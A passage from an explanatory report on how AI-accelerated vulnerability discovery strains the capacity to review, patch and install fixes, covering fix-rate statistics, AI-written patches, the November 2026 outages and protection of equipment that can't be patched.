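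The European Union's reporting requirement is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, more information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other duties apply from December 2027.

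This duty doesn't cover a flaw that an AI tool finds but nobody exploits, so the surge in discoveries doesn't by itself fill the EU's database with unpatched flaws. While the law was still a draft, security experts warned that such a database would attract spies and criminals. The final version lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries' teams, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

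The duty depends on reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission. Amazon's detection of 17 October might not have met that standard, because Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked. If a manufacturer whose product contained PHP had proof of a successful break-in that day, it would have had to warn the authorities by 18 October, three days before it had a patch for its customers.

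## Who writes the fixes, and how many they can write

Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds, according to Anthropic. An AI agent can draft a patch much faster, but someone still has to decide whether the draft fixes the right problem, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get it into every version people use.

### The steps of a repair

A repair starts with diagnosing the mistake behind the symptom. Suppose a program crashes because it copies 300 characters into a space meant for 200. A developer could add a check just before the copy, which could stop the reported attack and pass every test. But if another part of the program calculated the size wrongly, everything else that relies on that calculation is still unsafe.

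The last step is often backporting, which means carrying a fix from the newest code to older versions that people still run. The older code may differ so much that the patch no longer fits.

| Step | What AI agents can do | What still needs a responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Reproduce the flaw and trace its cause | Knowing what the program was supposed to do |
| Design | Propose several fixes | Choosing one when each has a cost for users |
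| Review | Look for mistakes in a patch | Accepting the change |
| Testing | Write tests and run them | Deciding how much testing is enough |
| Release | Check that the fix works after installation | Choosing the date and answering for failures |
| Backporting | Adapt the patch to older code | Deciding which versions still get fixes |

Review is hard to speed up because projects deliberately reserve it for a few experienced people. Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)* requires at least two senior members of the kernel team to approve a patch before it goes into a stable kernel. If an agent writes ten times as many patches, the same people have to read them all.

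Suppose each fix takes a team ten hours, including four to diagnose the flaw and write the patch. If an agent takes over those four hours of work, a team that fixed 15 flaws a month can fix 25. In the earlier worked example, where new code adds ten flaws a month, the team would then clear the backlog in 60 months instead of 180. But if reviewers need two extra hours per patch because no colleague can explain the code to them, the team can fix fewer than 19 flaws a month, and clearing the backlog takes about 103 months.

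Developers can easily forget to backport a security fix from the main code to released versions. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched open-source projects for security fixes that were in the main code but missing from the latest release. Nisimi told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the search returned thousands of results, though that isn't a count of confirmed flaws. Most of the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, since their notes on the change, which attackers can also read, often cited a security advisory.

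Nisimi says backporting, or adapting a patch to older versions of the software, stays manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams rarely find time to automate it. AI can do much of the other work in backporting. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers accepted every submitted backport produced by PortGPT, an AI agent that adapts patches to older kernels.

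### Why repair times look stable

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, reports vulnerabilities to software vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

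Google's Chrome browser team has become faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. Its median time to fix them was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws took 16 to 26 days to fix when the report named an AI system as the finder. Those reports may have come with better evidence or described more urgent flaws.

These medians leave out every report that nobody has fixed. Suppose a team receives 25 reports a year and fixes them all in about 100 days. The next year it receives 100 and fixes 25 of them at the usual speed. The median is still about 100 days, although 75 flaws remain open. Anthropic's two-week average has the same weakness. When Anthropic published that average in May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them.

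None of the sampled Zero Day Initiative advisories credits an AI system, so the figures don't show how vendors handle AI reports. The medians are also close to the 120-day deadline. If vendors plan their work around that deadline, better tools may not make them finish sooner.

### How many reports lead to a fix

The share of reports that lead to a fix varies enormously between programmes, as the figures that Lbath and colleagues collected show.

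| Programme | How it reports | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
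| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm, to November 2026 | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Fix rates were low before AI was used to search for bugs. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automatic fuzzing services run by Google, and neither relied on language models in the periods shown. OSS-Fuzz tests many open-source projects as part of their ordinary development, while syzbot sends its findings to Linux kernel developers. Both services' figures cover the 90 days after a report, which makes them easier to compare than the other figures, but a kernel bug may be harder to fix than one in a small library.

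The other programmes differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports. Big Sleep sent 87 reports, and Anthropic sent more than 5,000. A maintainer can give a rare, serious report attention that they could not give to each of hundreds. Lbath and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the differences to how finders send reports.

Most of Anthropic's reports remain open, including most of the older ones. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports, and maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 fixes. Even if all 629 were for reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have been open more than five months later. Over the same period, the number of open reports roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

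These counts contain errors in both directions. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory, and some of the open reports are duplicates. The counts also include fixes that Anthropic's reports didn't prompt. VulnCheck found several patches that were older than Anthropic's report, including one for an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had already found and supplied a fix for.

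Firm-reviewed reports led to a fix five times as often as direct ones. Severity explains part of the gap. In May, about three quarters of the reviewed reports described serious flaws, compared with fewer than one in six of the direct ones, and maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws and 2% of the others. If severity were the only difference, a fix would be about three times as likely for a reviewed report. The firms' checking may explain some of the remaining gap, since maintainers can start fixing a confirmed flaw straight away. Age doesn't explain the gap, because a larger share of the direct reports dates from before 22 May.

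Owners who search their own code seem to do much better. Companies used Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for checking one's own code, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies could change the code themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It also reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. Microsoft's 622 fixes in July fit the same pattern. But nobody can calculate what share of the flaws these owners fixed without knowing how many they found.

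Repair times can therefore be stable even though fix rates are low. Developers fix the flaws they choose to work on about as fast as before, but outsiders now send many projects far more reports than their developers can take on.

### Patches written by AI

By October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The projects accepted the fixes, so they were probably sound. But Lbath and colleagues note that few reports on AI patching include how many of the patches prove correct, and we can't calculate CodeMender's success rate without knowing how many of its patches failed.

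OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, a system in which agents find flaws in the company's services, write patches and test them on running copies of those services. The system grew out of an emergency effort that involved more than 250 people. Agents wrote all the patches, people reviewed the important changes, and OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes.

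That rate is low, but a company rolls back a patch when it notices a problem, and a patch that leaves part of the flaw in place may cause no visible trouble. About 7% of fixes in the older study of 4,080 patches were incomplete, so the 0.53% isn't evidence that agents write better patches than people. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of fixes or how long it monitored them. And it owns the systems, so it didn't have to persuade outside maintainers or support their old versions.

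Agents also helped with tasks besides writing patches. At first, OpenAI's staff had to look up which team was responsible for each flaw. Agents later took over most of this work, and the company accepted 90.6% of their assignments. Follow-up checks found that some patches in the main code had not reached all the machines that needed them.

OpenAI also cites Ramp, a financial technology company, whose agents found and fixed about 100 issues in the company's own code in six days while people reviewed the changes.

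Patch the Planet tests whether outsiders who report flaws can also supply the fixes. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs much of the programme, reported 37 accepted patches at the June launch in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By the firm's later count, its engineers had filed 2,055 reports and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had accepted 472 of those, or 70%, and the other 207 were still waiting.

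Only 23% of the reports had led to an accepted patch, mostly because two thirds had no patch. Trail of Bits' total includes reports that maintainers closed during triage, so fewer flaws were waiting for a fix than the total implies. The engineers may also have started with the flaws that were easiest to fix. Even so, with 70% of patches accepted, maintainers seem willing to take outside help when it comes as a finished patch.

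Access to the best models isn't the main obstacle. On one benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81 to 84% for two of OpenAI's models. Checking the patches is harder to automate. On another benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time, so a careful reviewer would probably reverse about 15 of every 100 decisions such a judge made.

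### More staff, grants and faster releases

Bank of America brought in its 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff, according to *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt* (Neely, 2026). The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the third-quarter cost at "a couple hundred million dollars plus". That sum also covers work on money-laundering controls, and the bank hasn't said how much went to security. If all $200 million had gone to the contractors, each would have cost $200,000 for three months, so the sum probably covers much more than their pay.

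The bank also hasn't published how many flaws the contractors fixed, so the contractors' effect on its capacity is unknown. Some of the flaws were in the bank's own systems and some were in its suppliers'. Contractors can install a supplier's patch but usually can't write it.

Paying a volunteer project's existing maintainers would help it more than hiring contractors, who don't know the code and can't approve changes. Someone on the curl team who has three hours a week for the project could spend about 40 on it if paid a full-time salary. But some volunteers don't want to give up their other jobs, and a one-year grant may not persuade them to.

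Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process bug reports. Its announcement included no funding amount or target for fixes. To show whether such grants work, funders would need to publish how many flaws each project fixed before and after receiving the money.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has tried to shorten the wait for finished fixes. It used to release security fixes for the kernel on a two-week cycle and other fixes on a four-week cycle. It is now merging these into a single two-week cycle, with a new cycle starting every week (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*). Canonical builds the kernels and checks that they start in the first week, then tests them on certified hardware in the second.

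A security fix still spends two weeks in this process, but it waits less time for the next cycle to start. If the old cycles ran back to back, the average wait has fallen from one week to half a week, and the total time from three weeks to two and a half. By the same calculation, the total for other fixes has fallen from six weeks to two and a half.

Users who can't wait may take a kernel after the first week, before the hardware tests. Canonical also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure if a safe one exists. These changes deliver fixes sooner, but they don't increase how many patches senior developers can review.

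### Removing many flaws at once

Lbath and colleagues cite Alex Gaynor, a security engineer, and Daniel Stenberg of curl among those who argue that fixing flaws one at a time never leads to secure software. In the worked example, the software never becomes secure if new code adds flaws as fast as the team can repair them.

Memory-safe languages prevent flaws in how programs use memory. Rust, for example, checks a program's use of memory while the developer builds it or while it runs, and blocks most of the memory errors that C and C++ allow.

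The share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, probably in part because there were fewer memory errors, and not only because other flaws became more common. Suppose Android had 100 vulnerabilities in 2019, 76 of them memory errors. If the number of memory errors had stayed at 76, the total would have had to reach 380 by 2025 for their share to fall to 20%. If the total had stayed at 100, no more than 20 would have been memory errors. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 24, there would have been only about six memory errors.

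Of the 15 defences that Lbath and colleagues graded, only memory-safe languages had strong evidence, but that evidence mainly concerns new code. Developers who write their next feature in Rust add fewer flaws, but the flaws in their old C code remain. Rewriting that code would remove its memory errors, but the developers would then have to check that the new version behaves like the old one. Missing permission checks would also remain, because developers have to specify who may see an invoice, whatever language they use.

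Mathematical proof is another way to rule out a class of errors in existing code. Anthropic used language models to prove that 239 entry points (places where other programs can call a library) in 123 software libraries can't crash as long as the input stays below a certain size. Such a proof replaces many bug reports, but it covers only the property that someone chose to prove. Lbath and colleagues note that systems with proofs have mostly failed where they connect to unproven parts.

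Deleting code also removes flaws that nobody has found yet. If a product has 1,000 hidden flaws spread evenly through its code, deleting a fifth of the code removes about 200. A team with time for five extra fixes a month would need 40 months to repair that many, and would have to find them first.

Anthropic used Claude to remove a fifth of the code that an attacker can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely. In another study that Lbath and colleagues cite, researchers built Linux kernels with only the features a particular machine needed, which removed 50 to 85% of the code an attacker could try to exploit.

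A kernel tailored this way protects only the machine that runs it, and Linux's maintainers still have to repair the full version. Deleting a feature for everyone saves them that work, but some people may depend on the feature. Maintainers often can't tell whether anyone does, because people don't have to register to use free software. Announcing the removal a few releases ahead gives users time to object or to offer to maintain the feature themselves.

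### Who should pay when volunteers do the repairs

Many companies depend on software whose maintainers they don't pay. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free library, and a flaw in it will cost each of them $1,000 on average. Fixing it costs $20,000. Together the companies would save $980,000 after paying for the fix, but a company that paid alone would spend $20,000 to save $1,000. Each does better by waiting for another to pay, so the flaw may stay open.

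Neely expects contracts with suppliers to settle who pays for flaws that AI exposes. That may work for commercial software, where a customer can demand repairs or refuse to renew, but not for a volunteer project, which usually has no contract with its users and gives its code away without a warranty. A company that sells a product containing the code does have contracts with its customers, who could require it to contribute to the upkeep of the free components it uses.

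The finders could pay instead, since their reports create the work. AI companies can afford to, and they gain publicity when they announce new findings. But they didn't create the flaws, and charging them for each report would give them a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Asking large finders to supply a tested patch, or the money for someone to write one, would deter fewer reports if they could still report a dangerous flaw without either.

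The companies that use the software should pay most of the cost of repairs, because they benefit from them and would bear most of the losses. A shared fund with contributions in proportion to use would make companies less tempted to wait for others to pay, though they could still refuse to join. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to put more money into review, patches and backports than into further searches. Anthropic's reports alone include 4,458 that are still open, so another search would mostly lengthen the queue.

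## Installing fixes before attackers strike

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. Its release puts the others in more danger, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, where N is the number of days its patch has been public.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that, in tests, AI had turned public patches into working attacks within hours. Lbath and colleagues identify the model as Mythos Preview and the targets as browser engines, the parts of a browser that process web pages. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has also developed attacks against six Firefox releases, using only information that was public when each one came out. These tests don't measure how often attackers use AI this way.

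Faster attacks lengthen the dangerous period less than one might expect. In the earlier example, where a fix takes 60 days, building the exploit in a few hours instead of 10 days adds only about ten days. Attackers can hardly get faster than that, so the length of the period then depends almost entirely on how quickly owners install patches.

### How long installation takes

Most organisations are slow to install fixes, even for flaws that attackers are known to use. Lbath and colleagues cite the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. An organisation that has patched 99 of its 100 affected machines hasn't fully remediated the flaw, so this figure doesn't mean that three quarters of machines were open to attack, though an intruder may need only one. In large companies, a patch for programs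 on staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

Automatic updates help, though perhaps not enough to protect most machines before attackers strike. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, updates that installed themselves silently reached half of the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for updates that users had to install. If machines receive a patch at a constant rate, silent updates cut the average exposure by a third, from about 59 days to 39. But after five days, about 88% of machines would still lack the patch, compared with 92% with manual updates.

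Flaws in shared components take even longer to fix, because after a library's maintainers release a patch, the developers of every program that includes the library have to adopt the new version and release their own update. Tools can propose these changes automatically. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which projects accepted 65% of such proposals for security updates and 3% broke the build, meaning the program could no longer be assembled. Even so, most projects kept some outdated components.

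### Whether attacks come sooner

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws gives no sign that attackers have become faster. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws listed there within 90 days of their CVE record appearing. The median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Between 24 and 30% of each year's entries were listed on or before the day their CVE record appeared. For those flaws, even an owner who patched on the first day may have been too late.

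Public exploit code hasn't appeared earlier either. In 2026, it appeared a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, calculated the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. It was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, five days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Most of the drop came before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

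The two series can both be right, because Mandiant used a mean and counted from the patch. For example, if attackers first exploited one flaw 40 days before its patch, another five days after and a third 14 days after, the mean would be −7 days but the median would be five days. A few long-running zero-day attacks can pull the mean below zero without any change in how fast attackers exploit published patches. Mandiant's figure is therefore good evidence that patching alone can't stop many attacks, but only weak evidence that AI has shortened the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch is released.

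Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat trend in CISA's data. Defenders may have handled more findings at the same pace, or attackers may not yet use AI at scale or may use it in ways the catalogues don't capture. The data also don't show whether the trend continues into the autumn, because the 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

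On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to restricted ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

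Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the reports don't show how many. The number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports, because a single break-in at a supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

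In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source AI platform that attackers had used to automate several phases of their work (The Washington Post, *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once*, 2026). On 5 December, it warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

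These reports are consistent with the catalogue, even apart from the dates. CISA lists a flaw once, however many organisations attackers use it against. If AI lets them attack far more organisations through the same flaws, the number of victims rises while the median time to listing stays the same. The NCSC describes this kind of increase, in which attackers did familiar things more often and more cheaply.

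The catalogue also leaves out undetected attacks and attacks through stolen passwords. Because CISA waits for evidence before listing a flaw, the first attack may come long before the listing. A better measure would record how many organisations attackers broke into through each flaw, and how many days after the patch each break-in happened. Nobody publishes these figures for a broad range of organisations.

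The PHP flaws give some idea of how quickly attackers target widely used software. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws a day after the patches came out. A few people with automated scanners can make millions of attempts, so the figure is evidence of how quickly attackers acted, not of how many websites they compromised.

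### The outages of 12 to 17 November

Installing patches quickly is risky, because some of them break the systems they are meant to protect. When several large organisations had outages in the same week of November, many people suspected that hurried patching was breaking systems on a large scale. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that flaws found by AI had put "enormous pressure" on governments and companies to install fixes, and that the evidence so far pointed towards legitimate efforts to secure systems.

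In *Incidents in the news*, Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, collected what was known about nine outages. By 18 November, only the one at the National Security Agency (NSA) had been explicitly tied to patching vulnerabilities (Hochstein, 2026). The table gives the stated causes of the five most discussed outages, including what the organisations have published since.

| System | Date | Stated cause | Link to patching a vulnerability |
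|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | A hidden defect in a July update, set off by heavy load | None stated |
| US air traffic control | 13 November | Incompatible routers or a configuration error | None stated |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | None stated |
| NSA internal network | 17 November | Patches for PHP | Yes |
| Apple services | 17 November | A faulty internal update | None stated |

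A Microsoft 365 outage lasted almost 24 hours and cut off email for customers in more than 70 countries. Microsoft blamed a defect in a July update to the servers that connect users to its email service. Under heavy load, the defect made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of computing power and memory. Constantin (2026) explained in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem is worse on machines with many processor cores, and that Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

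The update caused no trouble for more than three months. Then nearly 14% of the server capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft's Teams program moved to the same servers, and North American use reached its daily peak (Microsoft, 2026). The company attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report of 20 November. Each time a server froze, the system sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

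This was a latent software flaw, though it didn't take an attacker to trigger it. It came from an update that had been running for months, so the outage is poor evidence that companies were rushing patches in November.

**Air traffic control.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after its network became unstable at 17 of its 22 en route control centres. About 12,462 flights were cancelled, though not all because of the stop. The agency traced the problem to roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and found no sign of a cyberattack. One suspected source was a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router.

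The parties still disagree about the cause. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's manufacturer had said earlier that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that a configuration error and inadequate monitoring had contributed (Airways Magazine, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*). In all three accounts, the trouble began with the installation of new network equipment, not a security patch.

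JPMorgan Chase attributed its outage, which delayed payments between several banks, to a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems. Apple blamed an internal update for problems with iCloud, Apple Pay and other services. Neither explanation rules out a security patch. Hochstein also cites a report that bank executives and the NSA told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. The executives may know more about their systems than their companies have published, but outsiders can't check the claim without details.

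In October, the NSA recommended that others install the PHP patches. Four weeks after the first patches came out, patching disrupted NSANet, the network its employees use for classified messages, for three days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to multiple sources, so the evidence is fairly strong. By 20 November the agency was working almost normally.

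Four large outages can happen in one week without a common cause. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about failing services, recorded four that week, compared with an average of slightly more than one (Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). If large outages occur independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, four or more will happen in about 2.6% of weeks, or roughly once a year. In the previous twelve months, two other weeks had more than four.

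Downdetector's figures also suggest that hurried patching wasn't breaking public services everywhere. October was quiet even though organisations around the world were patching PHP that month, and large outages in the US and UK have become rarer since about 2022. But the figures don't identify what caused an outage, and they leave out failures the public never sees, such as any on NSANet, which has no customers to report them. If hurried patches mostly break internal systems, the damage could be widespread without appearing in this data.

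### Testing time against exposure time

An organisation that tests a patch before installing it is less likely to break its systems, but it stays exposed for longer. How long it should test depends on how much harm a day of exposure is likely to cause.

Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a failure that would cost $200,000. Installing it untested then costs $4,000 on average. Each day of testing halves the remaining chance of failure, and each day without the patch adds an expected loss from attacks, E. After T days of testing, the total expected cost is

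E·T + 4,000 × 2^(−T).

| System | Loss from attacks per day | Install at once | Test 1 day | Test 2 days | Test 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public website under heavy attack | $10,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $21,000 | $50,125 |
| Public website in normal times | $1,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5,125 |
| Internal system | $100 | $4,000 | $2,100 | $1,200 | $625 |

The same patch should go onto the website under attack immediately and onto the internal system after about five days. A company-wide rule such as "test every patch for two days" would cost $17,000 more than necessary on the website and almost $600 more on the internal system.

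If AI lets attackers move sooner, E rises in the first days after a patch, and the best testing time gets shorter. E rises more for a public website, which an outsider can reach directly, than for an internal network, where the same flaw is usually useful only to someone already inside. NSANet is presumably more like an internal network. That would have justified longer testing unless the agency had reason to fear an intruder inside, but nobody outside the agency knows how long it tested.

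An owner can switch a system off when no patch exists yet, or when the system is too important to patch without testing and too exposed to leave alone. On 21 October, US agencies told organisations using PHP to update immediately or take systems offline (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). In the example, a website that earns $3,000 a day should go offline until a patch arrives if staying online means facing a loss of $10,000 a day. A hospital usually can't switch off its record system.

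The NCSC uses the term "patch wave" for the many security updates it expects organisations will have to install within a short time, and advises them to prepare before it arrives. It advises first updating systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, because exposure does the most harm there. It also warns that patching won't be enough for old equipment that no longer receives updates. Organisations can do much of the preparation by listing which programs run on which machines, automating their tests, and deciding who may approve an emergency update at night.

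The example holds only if longer testing finds more problems, which depends on how realistic the tests are. Microsoft's testing missed the defect because its test machines lacked the many cores that made the defect dangerous, and another month on the same hardware would probably have found nothing. A day of testing with realistic machines and traffic can reveal more than weeks of unrealistic tests, so realism becomes more valuable as testing time shrinks.

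### Phased rollout and rollback

In a phased rollout, an organisation installs a patch on a few machines, watches them, and continues only if they keep working. If a faulty patch goes onto 10 of 1,000 machines first, it breaks 10 instead of 1,000. The other 990 remain vulnerable for longer, so the first phase should be short when attacks are under way. It should also include every important type of machine, since a fault may affect only one type.

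A phased rollout works best against faults that appear immediately, such as systems that fail to restart. It would not have caught Microsoft's defect unless a server with many cores had come under very heavy load during one of the phases. By November, the faulty code was on gateway servers worldwide, so the servers that took over the traffic had the same defect. The barriers that should have kept a failure in one region from spreading also failed, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

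Keeping some servers on the old version for longer would help against such a defect, but when the update is a security patch, it would also leave those servers open to attack. Organisations could reduce that risk by keeping the old version only on reserve machines that receive no traffic until the others fail.

Rolling back a bad patch, which means returning to the previous working version, limits the damage but also restores the vulnerability when attackers can study the patch. An organisation that rolls back a security fix therefore needs another protection, such as switching off the affected feature or restricting who can connect.

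Rollback also gets harder with time because developers make other changes that depend on the new version. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said the company's normal tools couldn't quickly undo a change made several months earlier. Engineers had to write an update that restored the code's earlier behaviour. The outage started at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and the engineers began installing the update 15 hours later. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so the engineers brought them back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific, then Europe.

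A team can prepare for a faulty update by practising rollbacks and by keeping security fixes separate from other changes. If a single update contains a security fix and ten new features, a fault in any of the features forces the team to choose between keeping a broken system and rolling back to a vulnerable one.

### Equipment that can't be patched quickly

Computers also control power stations, water pumps, medical devices and railway signals, and many of these computers can't be patched within days. Some run continuously, so the operator can install an update only during planned maintenance, which may come once a year. Others have safety approval for one version of the software, and a new version may need new tests. Some manufacturers have stopped supporting the equipment or gone out of business, so they won't release a patch.

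Even when a patch exists, deciding whether to install it can be hard, as it was for some patients with medical implants. In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a software update for vulnerable pacemakers, about 465,000 of which were in use in the country. The update took around three minutes and required a clinic visit. Based on the manufacturer's experience with earlier updates, about 0.003% of updated devices would stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient accepted. Nobody was known to have been harmed through the flaws. The agency told doctors and patients to discuss the risks instead of ordering everyone to update.

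**Isolation and segmentation.** If a machine has to keep running with a known flaw, its owner can make the machine harder for attackers to reach. Isolation cuts it off from other networks. Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only necessary connections between them, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't use it to connect directly to a pump. CISA's advisories on industrial equipment routinely recommend keeping control systems off the public internet, placing them behind firewalls and separating them from business networks.

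Isolating systems that can't be patched is popular advice, but the evidence for it is limited. Lbath and colleagues found that government guidance recommends it, but they found no measured outcomes. The best evidence for separation comes from web browsers. After Google changed Chrome to run each website in its own compartment, reports of bugs that let one site access another's data fell from nine to two in six months. Power stations differ from browsers, but the principle is the same, and the case for separation is stronger where repair is impossible. In Faghani's simulation, faster repair helped more than weaker links between systems, but operators without a patch don't have that option.

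Isolation also weakens over time as engineers connect laptops for maintenance, suppliers ask for remote access, and managers want live data in the office. Each connection may be reasonable, but together they can undo the isolation without anyone deciding to. Operators therefore have to keep checking which connections exist. Even a network cut off from the internet still needs protection against an infected laptop or memory stick.

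Operators can limit the harm from a successful attack if they are able to run the equipment without its computers. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored it within hours by sending staff to close the switches at substations by hand. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The authority's staff switched to manual operation without losing the water supply.

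Both recoveries depended on equipment that people could still operate by hand and on staff who knew how. A utility that has removed its manual controls or no longer has people near its remote sites can't do the same. Manual operation also takes far more workers, so it may last for a few days at one utility but not for weeks at many. Regular drills would show how long an operator could keep running this way.

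The only permanent fix for a device that its manufacturer no longer supports is to replace it. In February 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to remove routers, firewalls and similar devices from the edge of their networks once manufacturers stop supporting them, with deadlines of 12 to 18 months. That is fast for a large organisation, but attackers can build an attack in hours, so agencies still have to protect the old devices in the meantime. The order doesn't bind private utilities or hospitals, many of which would also struggle to pay for replacements.

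Replacing old equipment can itself cause failures, as the FAA found in November. L3Harris was moving from copper lines to fibre because the copper had become increasingly hard to support, and it had completed more than 70% of the move largely without interruptions. Then one upgrade contributed to the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. Operators can reduce this risk by running the old and new equipment side by side for a while and watching the network closely during each change, which Duffy said L3Harris had not done adequately. After the failure, the FAA switched off one function on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations of that make. By 2 December, the FAA had not announced that installations had resumed, and L3Harris was still asking the manufacturer for a software fix.

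## Hidden flaws in pipes, laws and published research

One software patch can repair millions of machines, but a city has to dig up each lead pipe separately, a legislature has to vote to close a loophole, and a journal can't recall the copies of a faulty paper that people have already read. Finding flaws faster with AI can create a backlog in all of these areas, but repairs are delayed for different reasons in each.

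### Choosing where to dig in Flint

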